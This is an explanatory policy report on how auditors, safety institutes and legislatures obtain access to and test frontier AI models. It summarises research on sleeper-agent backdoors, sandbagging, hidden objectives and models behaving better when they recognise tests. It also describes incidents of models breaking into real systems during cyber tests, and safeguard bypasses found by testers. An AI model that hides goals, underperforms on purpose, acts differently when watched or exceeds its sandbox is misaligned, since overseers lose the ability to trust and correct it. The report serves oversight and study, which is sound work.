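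An audit office could afford to run a model enough times to find a fault that appears at random, but not one that appears only on a rare trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 could have run such a model a million times and seen nothing wrong. If the trigger were a particular ten-digit number, each random guess would have one chance in ten billion of finding it. A 95% chance of finding the fault would take about 30 billion runs, or $1.5 billion at five cents each.

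A smarter search sometimes does better than random guessing, but Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a trigger that no feasible black-box search will find. Their proof covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Simpler methods can defeat an ordinary test. Most black-box audits would probably miss a model's bias toward one official if it appeared only when that official's name was combined with a certain phrase.

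### Access with the safeguards off

Testing a model with its safeguards off gives a better measure of its abilities and can also show what it is inclined to do. In 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 this way, asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. UK AISI left the internet connection on, as it usually did in such tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI published a report on the incident on August 4 and no longer leaves the connection on by default.

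Nine of the 43 runs were bad, or about 21 percent, a rate high enough for the testers to detect in very few runs. If none had been bad, they could have ruled out only a rate above about seven percent. The result applies only to the test conditions and does not show how often a released model with its filters on would do the same, which matters more to most users.

To answer both questions, testers need the model with and without its safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of its safeguards, from none to the full set, so they could see which layer stopped an attack. The institutes found ways to bypass the safeguards, and Anthropic said that one bypass led it to restructure its defenses. A tester with only the finished product would have known that an attack failed, but not whether it nearly succeeded.

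### What testers can learn from a model's internals

White-box access is most useful when a model may be hiding something. UK AISI and outside researchers tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. A red team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team could not reliably identify which ones. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models convincingly. Methods that examined the models' internal activity did better, but the red team had found ways to mislead them too.

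Further training worked best. After the blue team trained the sandbagging models on a single correct example of the task, the models performed at full strength. An overseer who wants to know what a model can do at its best should therefore ask for permission to fine-tune it. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

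Access to internals can also help testers evaluate models that recognize tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. So at least part of its good behavior in tests seems to have come from recognizing them. Testers with access only to its answers could have suspected this but could not have run the experiment.

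### The hidden-objectives experiment

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, directly compared auditors with different levels of access. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, first gave a Claude model a hidden objective. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. The researchers wrote fictional documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained the Claude model on these documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases.

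The model began to exploit the other five as well, although nobody had trained it to. This suggested that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit this goal when people asked.

Four teams who knew none of this then looked for worrying behavior in the model and tried to explain it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

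Between them, the successful teams tried to provoke revealing responses from the model and searched its training data for anything that might explain its odd answers. They also used sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often label. If a pattern is active while the model adds chocolate to a recipe that doesn't need it, a researcher can look for training documents that activate the same pattern. In this case, the search could lead to documents about the biases of reward models.

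Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped, especially because access to the weights came with access to the training data. The experiment was also easier than a real case in one important way, because somebody who secretly trained a model to be loyal to them would be unlikely to leave documents explaining the plan in the training data.

The researchers later tried eight techniques separately, this time knowing the answer. Some worked without the training data. One was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, which worked because the model had learned not to reveal the secret mainly when writing as the assistant. This technique doesn't require access to the weights, but most chat products don't allow it.

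Later work has made the advantage of white-box access look less certain. In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same puzzle to an AI agent that could question the model and examine its internals. The agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when the researchers combined the findings of many agents working in parallel. *AuditBench* (2026) tested a similar agent on 56 models with planted behaviors, including secret loyalties to particular countries. The agent did best with black-box tools that wrote many varied prompts for the model. Tools for examining internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own were of little use to the agent.

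*AuditBench* tested one AI agent, not human experts, who may use the same tools better. It also found that planted behaviors are harder to detect when the developer trains the model on examples of the behavior instead of documents that describe it. Together, the experiments suggest that an overseer that suspects a hidden objective should ask for the weights and the training data, but should not treat a failed search as proof that there is no hidden objective.

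### Internal documents, records and staff

An overseer may want to know about the company as well as the model, such as whether it monitors its own agents, who can change the weights, or whether managers overruled the safety staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the relevant information into four kinds: structural (policies and organization charts), procedural (internal reports and the design of controls), operational (staff interviews and incident records), and technical (logs, code and test results).

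Ordinary auditors could do much of this work. Gomez and colleagues think that tests of a model's behavior go out of date fastest and need the scarcest experts, while audits of how a company makes decisions stay current longer and use established methods. They cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days. An office like GAO could examine a company's release procedures with its existing staff, and its findings could still be accurate a year later, but it would not learn whether the model was dangerous.

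Records can also reveal rare events that testing would miss. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that its search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

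The company searched 481 million transcripts itself and found four incidents, or about one in 120 million, a rate far too low for an outsider to find any by sampling. METR's request helped mainly by prompting the company to search again. An overseer could do the same by asking for records, even if it read only a few of them.

METR has also sent people to work inside companies. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with an employee of the research group Redwood Research. Testers found new weaknesses in both exercises, according to METR's *Updates*. Nobody can test a monitoring system from outside if the company uses it only on internal work.

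### METR's October 2026 review

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if such misalignment exists. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

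METR checked this argument against a non-public version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

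The withheld material mattered most on monitoring, where examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report persuaded the reviewers that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This did not change their overall answer, but it affects how long the answer will hold. Good monitoring may keep the risk low for the next model too, but if the risk is low because current models have limited abilities, a more capable model could raise it within months. A legislator who read only the public report could have agreed with its conclusion but misunderstood why the risk was low.

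Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, working only from the internal report, without the wider access that METR received that month. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review but did neither. After its comments, they changed some wording and improved a method but kept their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, as they do for the withheld examples.

Other METR reviews suggest that evaluators who see private evidence may end up either agreeing or disagreeing with the developer. For its first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw unredacted drafts and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. After seeing extra non-public material, METR did not think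 Anthropic's report adequately supported that claim.

### Working inside the company

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can redact certain kinds of sensitive information and decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they oversee, though METR is there by invitation and lacks the examiners' legal powers.

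Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants outside evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR published the first results on November 5, in a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters to overseers because a company that automates much of its research might produce far more capable models before anyone outside notices.

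In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that catastrophic risk from automated research had been low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider would have struggled to dispute Anthropic's view on whether they had, because the relevant evidence is about how its own staff work.

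The public saw little of that evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, which is when a second expert opinion would be most useful.

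Earlier that year, METR had faced fewer redactions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. In June, METR (2026) said its deeper access had let it set limits on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

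An evaluator with deeper access learns more, but the people who read its report may not. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify cleanly, and would rather have investigators produce new evidence that other scientists can interpret for themselves. Publication would also make it harder for a company to choose a friendly evaluator, because outsiders could see whether the work was any good.

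Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions to protect their intellectual property. A legislature might partly avoid this problem by having its own cleared staff read the unredacted evidence without publishing it, though the staff would still need enough expertise to disagree with METR.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves, based on how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company, including its computers, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions.

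AAL-1 corresponds to the best audits being done when the proposal appeared in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to soon reach AAL-2, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company. METR's work inside Anthropic looks like a step towards AAL-2, although it has covered only some risks.

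AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any material deception by the company. Besides on-site access, they would need to know, for example, that the model they tested was the one the company actually used and that the company had no undisclosed important models.

The levels would be useful even to a legislature that never did its own audits. A committee told that experts had "independently tested" a model could ask for the level and learn whether they had tried the product for a week or read the company's internal records. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. Otherwise an agency could keep citing a favorable audit after the developer had replaced the model.

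### The British and American government testers

UK AISI and CAISI both rely on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Since then the two institutes have often received early versions of models, sometimes with the safeguards reduced or switched off. OpenAI also let UK AISI see internal details of how its safeguards worked. But Brundage and colleagues point out that developers generally grant this kind of access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing and scope of a test and what the testers publish.

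Political pressure can also threaten testers' access under a voluntary agreement. In 2026, a request from Washington to withhold models from British testers put UK AISI's early access in doubt.

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It is exempt from civil service pay limits, and in 2025 it advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. That is close to the ordinary US federal pay ceiling of $195,200, so the exemption mostly brought salaries up to what CAISI, the American institute, could already pay. CAISI began with far less money, as Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. Private evaluators can now raise sums comparable to UK AISI's budget. METR said in August 2026 that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months.

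The two institutes published joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. UK AISI has since published more than its American counterpart about what it learns from early access. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models and reported that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined. The report also found that safeguards were improving. UK AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The report did not name most of the models, so a legislator could learn about the trend but not about a particular company.

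CAISI's most detailed early report was about models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models' weights. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using leading American models. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's agreement to test the models or publish the results. An audit office with the staff and computers could examine such models in the same way, without a subpoena.

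### The European Commission's power to demand access

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal power that UK AISI and CAISI lack. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these do not settle whether the provider has complied with the law, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also evaluate models to investigate possible EU-wide risks from the most capable ones, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientific experts.

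For an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an API, the interface that software uses to query a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This goes well beyond black-box access, though the article doesn't mention weights or training data, and a company might dispute whether it covers them. The Commission may hold talks with the provider before requesting access, and the request must give reasons and a deadline. It can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to three percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

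The rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published an evaluation that used its power to demand access, so nobody knows how much access a reluctant company would give or how a court would interpret the article.

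The power also belongs to the EU's executive, the Commission. The European Parliament can question the Commission about its findings, but has no right under Article 92 to examine a model itself.

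## How legislatures, audit offices and inspectors general use and audit AI, 2023 to 2026

Congress and its support offices have far less access to frontier models than METR does. They mostly use the same commercial products as other customers, and they audit an agency's AI mostly by reading its documents and interviewing its officials.

### AI tools in Congress

In April 2023 the U.S. House of Representatives' Digital Service gave 40 ChatGPT Plus licenses to a group of aides from both parties. Two months later, according to the Brennan Center, the House limited staff to that paid version and let them use it only for research and evaluation, with non-sensitive data and the privacy settings turned on. In March 2024 the House's administrative office blocked Microsoft Copilot on House computers because it might send House data to unapproved cloud services.

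The House has since reversed that decision. POPVOX's *Early signs of AI tool adoption in House of Representatives spending* reports that the House has approved Copilot and is distributing about 6,000 one-year licenses for it. Both chambers have also approved Google's Gemini, and staff in both use ChatGPT.

Congressional aides use AI to condense bills, write memos, prepare for hearings and deal with letters from voters. Representative Julie Fedorchak said her office saves dozens of hours a week with a searchable database it built using ChatGPT, Quartz reports. But lobbyists and voters also use AI and now send offices longer, more detailed material, so reading it takes up some of the time saved. Offices don't always check AI output carefully. In June 2026, a summary of an amendment by Representative Anna Paulina Luna reached the House Rules Committee with "Claude responded" still in it.

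House spending records give a rough idea of what offices pay for AI. CNBC counted $113,740 in the twelve months to March 31, 2026, with $100,580 spent on ChatGPT and $13,160 on Anthropic's Claude, according to Quartz. The count excludes free accounts, most Senate spending, and AI features bundled into larger software contracts, including Copilot. POPVOX, a company that analyzes congressional data, searched for more products, such as the transcription service Otter.ai, and found $156,693 over 15 months, far less than the roughly $6.2 million the House paid to broader software and data suppliers in the same period. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was 3.5 times as high as a year earlier.

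The House has put little money into helping staff use AI tools. Wilson (2026) told a House subcommittee that the House's AI Center of Excellence had no dedicated staff or funding, in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, and was asking Congress to fund a new technology office, so Wilson had a reason to stress the gap. But Wilson had worked for the committee that supervises the House's administration and knew its procedures well.

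Wilson also complained that the House puts every new tool through the same security review, whatever its risk. Approval often takes more than a year, and some applicants never get a formal answer. Gomez and colleagues' estimate suggests that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so a tool built around one model could be three models behind by the time staff are allowed to use it.

### The CRS trial of AI bill summaries

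The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, summarizes the bills introduced in Congress and is thousands behind. Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, told senators in May 2026 that members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress. CRS has 12 people to summarize them, according to FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*.

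CRS and the Library's research group, LC Labs, tested six large language models on summarizing bills and found fewer than three percent of 3,000 summaries acceptable, according to Newlen's *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request* (2026). CRS's director, Karen Donfried, gave the House Administration Committee more details in June. The trial lasted two years and covered about 1,000 bills, and CRS judged the summaries on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026).

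So fewer than 90 summaries passed. Neither Newlen's statement nor press accounts of Donfried's testimony name the models or explain the grading. The figure is hard to interpret without those details, because a summary may have failed for one wrong date or for misdescribing the whole bill. Neither official gave a comparable figure for first drafts by CRS's own analysts. They also didn't say how long an analyst would need to correct an AI draft, which matters more for clearing a backlog.

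The overall figure also does not show how the models differed. Six models summarizing 1,000 bills each would have produced 6,000 summaries, so either each model got only some of the bills or CRS graded only some of the results. If each model wrote 500 of the 3,000 summaries and one model wrote all the acceptable ones, that model's success rate would still have been below 18 percent. Unless CRS divided the work very unevenly, even the best model did badly by CRS's standard.

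The models were probably quite old by the time Congress heard the result. In March 2024 Newlen, then CRS's interim director, said that CRS was developing five models to summarize bills, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). After the trial CRS turned to a different approach, which it planned in detail between October 2025 and March 2026. Most of the testing therefore probably used models from 2025 or earlier, and some may have been from 2023. The best models of late 2026 would almost certainly do better, but nobody can tell how much better by CRS's standard until CRS repeats the test.

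The committee's members nevertheless took the result as a finding about AI in general. FedScoop described them as "stunned", and Representative Julie Johnson warned against "a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy. Her caution may be sensible, but an undated trial of unnamed models is weak evidence for it. Brundage and colleagues criticize AI companies for publishing test results without the exact conditions, and CRS, which works for Congress, left out similar details when it reported its trial.

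CRS plans a better comparison in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. It intends to spend 12 months evaluating ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot, according to Legis1, a legislative news service. The companies regularly change the models behind these products, so the new result will be as hard to use as the old one if CRS does not record which version wrote each summary. CRS could also publish the bills and the graded summaries so that others could run the same test on each new model.

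### How accurate is accurate enough?

Newlen told a House hearing in March 2026 that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) could not risk a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson objected that no AI system can meet that standard, and that a platform costing millions would go unused while CRS waited for a system that could.

CRS has reason to be strict, since members and their staff rely on its work partly because they don't have to check it. An error in an official summary can therefore do more harm than one from an aide's chatbot. But CRS's analysts presumably make mistakes too, and leaving a bill without a summary doesn't help anyone. A better test would be whether an AI draft corrected by an analyst is as accurate as a summary the analyst wrote alone, and whether it takes less time.

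CRS seems to be moving in this direction. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that CRS had divided the work of summarizing a bill into steps and was looking for steps that AI could do. One is identifying bills that are heading for a vote, so that analysts can summarize those first. The committee's chairman, Bryan Steil, wanted CRS to be bolder. He praised a tool built by Representative Keith Self's staff that summarizes a bill, recommends a floor strategy and drafts a statement of the bill's regulatory effects. Steil said in his opening statement that each run costs less than a dollar, but he did not give an error rate there.

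CRS has had more success with tools that sort large amounts of text. In fiscal year 2025 it gave its staff six new data models. One summarizes the public comments on a proposed regulation and estimates how favorable they are, according to the Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026). A committee questioning an agency about a rule could use it to quickly learn what thousands of commenters objected to. A few misread comments would also do less damage than a mistake in a bill summary.

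### The Library's request for its own platform

The Library asked Congress for $5.446 million a year and seven new posts for an AI platform, a secure cloud system on which it could train and run models. About $3.35 million of this would pay for computing and technical support. CRS would get $1.622 million (about 1.2 percent of its current budget), mostly for five data scientists, and the Library's collections staff would get the rest.

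The main argument for the platform is confidentiality. CRS promises members that nobody will find out what they asked it, so it can't put their questions into an ordinary chatbot. Newlen also wants to train models on legislative data, which he expects to make them more accurate. Wilson advised Congress against paying for custom models through multiyear contracts, because commercial models improve so quickly that the custom ones would be out of date on delivery. This seems a stronger objection to training models than to the secure system, on which CRS could run whichever commercial model was best.

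Newlen warned that CRS's plan for bill summaries would very likely become obsolete if work did not start in fiscal year 2027. That fiscal year began two months ago, and it is unclear whether Congress has provided the money.

The platform would mainly bring CRS closer to parity of use. Its data scientists would build tools for CRS's analysts, and the Library did not propose that they test frontier models for committees. But people who regularly check whether a model's summaries are reliable would also be well prepared to read a developer's test results critically.

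### GAO's tools and strategy

GAO is only slightly further along. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, rates the office's progress in five areas as foundational, developing or advanced. It rates data and infrastructure as foundational, meaning exploratory and at an early stage, and the other four areas (governance, choice of AI projects, workforce and monitoring) as developing.

A list on GAO's website showed ten uses of AI as of March 2026, five of them in operation. GAO's staff use AI to search the findings of audits of organizations that receive federal money, to group public comments by theme, and to turn documents into tables that a computer can analyze. They also use it to find the passages in bills that order GAO to do an audit, and to summarize GAO's employee survey. A general AI assistant for staff was still a late-stage prototype. None of the ten was a tool for testing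 another agency's model.

Under GAO's strategy, a person must review any AI-generated material that informs an audit, and GAO must be able to trace it to a source and disclose that it used AI. GAO also holds that AI cannot replace visiting a site and talking to the people there. These rules matter because an agency may dispute the evidence in a GAO report, and an auditor cannot defend even a correct figure without explaining where it came from.

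GAO also sees AI as one way to cope with having fewer staff. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) asked Congress for $860 million, 5.9 percent more than the year before. Even with that increase, GAO expected to employ the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. Brown, the acting comptroller general, told senators that AI could speed up audits and free staff for harder work, but that GAO would first have to spend money on technology and training.

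The strategy also commits GAO to teaching its staff how to audit other agencies' AI, including its security and safety. The training courses were still in preparation in August 2026, but an internal group that started in 2023 already brings together people who work on such audits.

### Inspectors general as AI users

At least one inspector general has asked for money for similar tools. The Library of Congress's IG, whose office has 14 posts and a budget of $4.5 million, requested another $200,000 to move its software to the cloud and buy "closed loop" AI. That term generally means tools that keep an office's data inside its own system. The AI would do simple, time-consuming work and look for patterns in data about the Library's operations. Many executive-branch IGs have far fewer staff than in 2024 and could use the same help.

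The Library of Congress also expects the change to make its IG more independent, because the office would rely less on the Library's own monitoring software. Senate staff who worked on the CIA's network depended in a similar way on the agency they were overseeing. But the IG would then rely more on commercial suppliers, and one of them might be involved if the office ever investigated how the Library bought its AI.

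### The VA's clinical chat tools

Some IGs have begun to audit AI as well. In 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system, examined two general-purpose chat tools, the department's own VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. VA staff could use both for work involving patient information. The IG had already warned the department in a preliminary memo that generative AI posed a risk to patient safety.

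The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* found that the department had not classified its two chat tools as "high-impact," although staff could use them for clinical notes. White House guidance from 2025 tells agencies to identify high-impact uses of AI and manage their risks. The VA had put a specialized tool for writing up medical appointments in that category, so that tool required testing before use and human oversight. VA leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for checking the results.

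The IG also found that the department had no specific way to report safety problems caused by AI-written notes, and that the officials in charge of the tools had done little to coordinate with the VA's patient safety center. The head of the VA's health system agreed with two of the IG's three recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the third, which was to define what clinical work the chat tools may be used for.

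The IG could establish all this from policies and interviews, without access to either model's internals. But its published summary gives no error rate for the tools, such as how often they leave out a drug or invent a symptom. That rate could not be reliably calculated from the VA's own records, because nobody had set up a way to collect the errors.

An IG could measure this with black-box access, which any authorized VA employee already has. Reviewers could give a tool a set of records and ask clinicians to check the notes it wrote. About 300 notes would probably reveal a serious error that occurs in one note in 100, and checking them at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. The reviewers would not know why the tool made the error or whether the supplier's next update would fix it, but they could decide whether doctors should be using it.

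### GAO's report on buying AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026, examined how agencies buy AI. Auditors studied 13 purchases in depth at four agencies: the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the VA, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. They read 44 contracts and agreements, along with program documents, and interviewed the officials involved. To choose the military cases, they and defense officials reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

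GAO found that none of the four agencies was systematically recording what it learned from buying AI. The White House budget office had told agencies to share these lessons through a common website, but agency officials said they weren't prepared to because their policies did not require them to collect the information. As a result, one agency could negotiate good contract terms on testing or data rights without the others hearing about them. GAO recommended that all four change their policies, and they agreed.

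These findings could help anyone who later wants to examine a model. GAO's access rights at a contractor depend largely on the contract, so auditors will have more access if agencies learn to ask for testing rights when they buy.

But the audit left open some of the questions that had worried Congress. GAO noted concerns that suppliers might train models on flawed data and that a model's performance might decline over time. Contracts and interviews can show whether an agency asked about these problems, but not whether they occurred. GAO's description of its methods mentions no tests of the models. It also chose the 13 cases for variety, so they can't show how common a problem is across the government.

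GAO's audit ran from October 2024 to April 2026, but the newest contract in its sample dated from February 2025. The sample therefore excluded the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which came later that year. GAO also looked at some widely publicized deals from fiscal year 2025, but in less depth.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch government, examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using and checked each against the same basic requirements for management, data, the model, privacy and computer security. Only three met them all. Among the other six, the court found weak control over how the algorithms performed, and risks of bias, data leaks and unauthorized access.

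The common checklist in the Dutch method has an advantage over GAO's approach because it lets a parliament compare different ministries' systems and repeat the same questions a few years later. But most of the systems it was used on were much simpler than a frontier model, and the public bodies using them could usually explain what they did. An agency that rents a frontier model over the internet can show auditors its own controls, but it often knows little about the model's training data or how the developer tested it. Auditors using the Dutch method would then mainly learn what the agency had failed to ask its supplier.

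### Buying from the companies under oversight

Congress is buying AI from companies that it may soon regulate or investigate. ChatGPT accounted for about 88 percent of the spending in CNBC's count. OpenAI has helped run ChatGPT training for senior House and Senate staff, and Microsoft trains House staff to use Copilot. Quartz reports that OpenAI spent $1 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and Anthropic spent nearly $1.6 million. Newlen told senators that he had recently discussed the Library's use of AI with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, though not in detail.

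The sums are too small to give Congress or the companies much financial leverage over each other, and an office can easily cancel a subscription. Congress has also long depended on companies it oversees. For example, committees have investigated Microsoft while writing their reports in Word. An AI model is different because it can influence what a report says. An aide who asks one for the five most important points in 400 pages of testimony may never read the rest.

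Confidentiality is a more immediate concern, because the company that runs a committee's chatbot may be the one under investigation. Business versions usually come with promises about who can see the data, and GAO plans to write standard contract terms to protect its data. GAO will also rely partly on "vendor assurance", meaning what the supplier tells it, for the security of commercial models, although an auditor would not normally accept such assurance from an agency without checking.

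According to Legis1, *The First Branch Forecast*, a publication about Congress, has asked whether Congress should own its AI tools instead of leaving its data and technology with the large AI companies. Ownership would help with confidentiality, but Congress would still need someone else's model to run on its system. Using several suppliers is cheaper, and it would let a committee investigating one company use another company's model, although a rival has its own interest in the outcome. Eric Petry of the Brennan Center told CNBC that legislators and their staff should try a range of AI products well before they write rules for the industry.

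There is no public evidence that a company has altered a model to mislead Congress. But a model could do worse work on some subjects without its users noticing, whether or not anyone intended it. In the sandbagging experiment by UK AISI and outside researchers, black-box methods failed to identify the models the red team had trained to underperform.

That experiment did not involve audit work, so applying its findings to audits is an inference. But if a model did worse whenever a task looked like an investigation of an AI company, an auditor who asked it to search for signs that a developer had hidden something might get a poor result and conclude that there was nothing to find.

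An overseer could check for this without the developer's help. It could give the model the same tasks twice, described once as an audit of an AI company and once as an audit of a shipping company. The people grading the answers wouldn't know which description the model had been given. If the model completed 30 percent of the items in the shipping audit and 20 percent in the AI audit, the overseer would need roughly 300 graded items under each description to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual five percent significance level. This assumes that the items are independent, and matching them in pairs could reduce the number. GAO could afford such a test, though it would have to repeat it for each new model.

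## How the US executive branch gained early access to frontier models in 2026

Between April and December 2026, parts of the US executive branch arranged to access some of the most capable AI models before the public could. For 18 days in June, the government also restricted two models that people were already using. As far as the public record shows, most legislators learned of these steps from companies or the press, usually after the executive branch had acted.

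### Claude Mythos Preview and the April briefings

In April, Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws. The company gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their own software first. OpenAI chose a tiered release for its GPT-5.4-Cyber model. Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* that both companies were working with federal agencies to give them access. Axios named no agency that already had Mythos Preview and did not indicate that a congressional committee, GAO or CRS would get it.

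Congress received briefings instead of early access. OpenAI and Anthropic separately gave classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff on the new models and the danger to critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it had briefed the White House and several House and Senate committees that week. Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff.

Staff could attend, unlike at Senator Rockefeller's briefing in 2003. But a company has a reason to make its model sound powerful if it wants government contracts, and to make its safeguards sound strong if it fears regulation. The law that requires intelligence agencies to keep certain committees "fully and currently informed" does not apply to AI companies.

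Around the same time, committee members had a different kind of briefing, on jailbroken models, which are models manipulated into ignoring their safeguards. They saw how such a model could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that most of what he saw was "readily off the shelf" and that Congress was "light years behind". The committee's staff could have repeated much of that demonstration in their own offices, which they could not have done with Mythos Preview.

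Mythos Preview also changed minds at the White House. President Trump began his term by trying to free AI companies from government constraints. By early May 2026, his staff were preparing to act as gatekeepers for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

### The June executive order

The White House withdrew a draft executive order on May 21, after Trump reportedly objected that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones. The draft would have asked developers to share the most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The order Trump signed on June 2 cut this period to 30 days.

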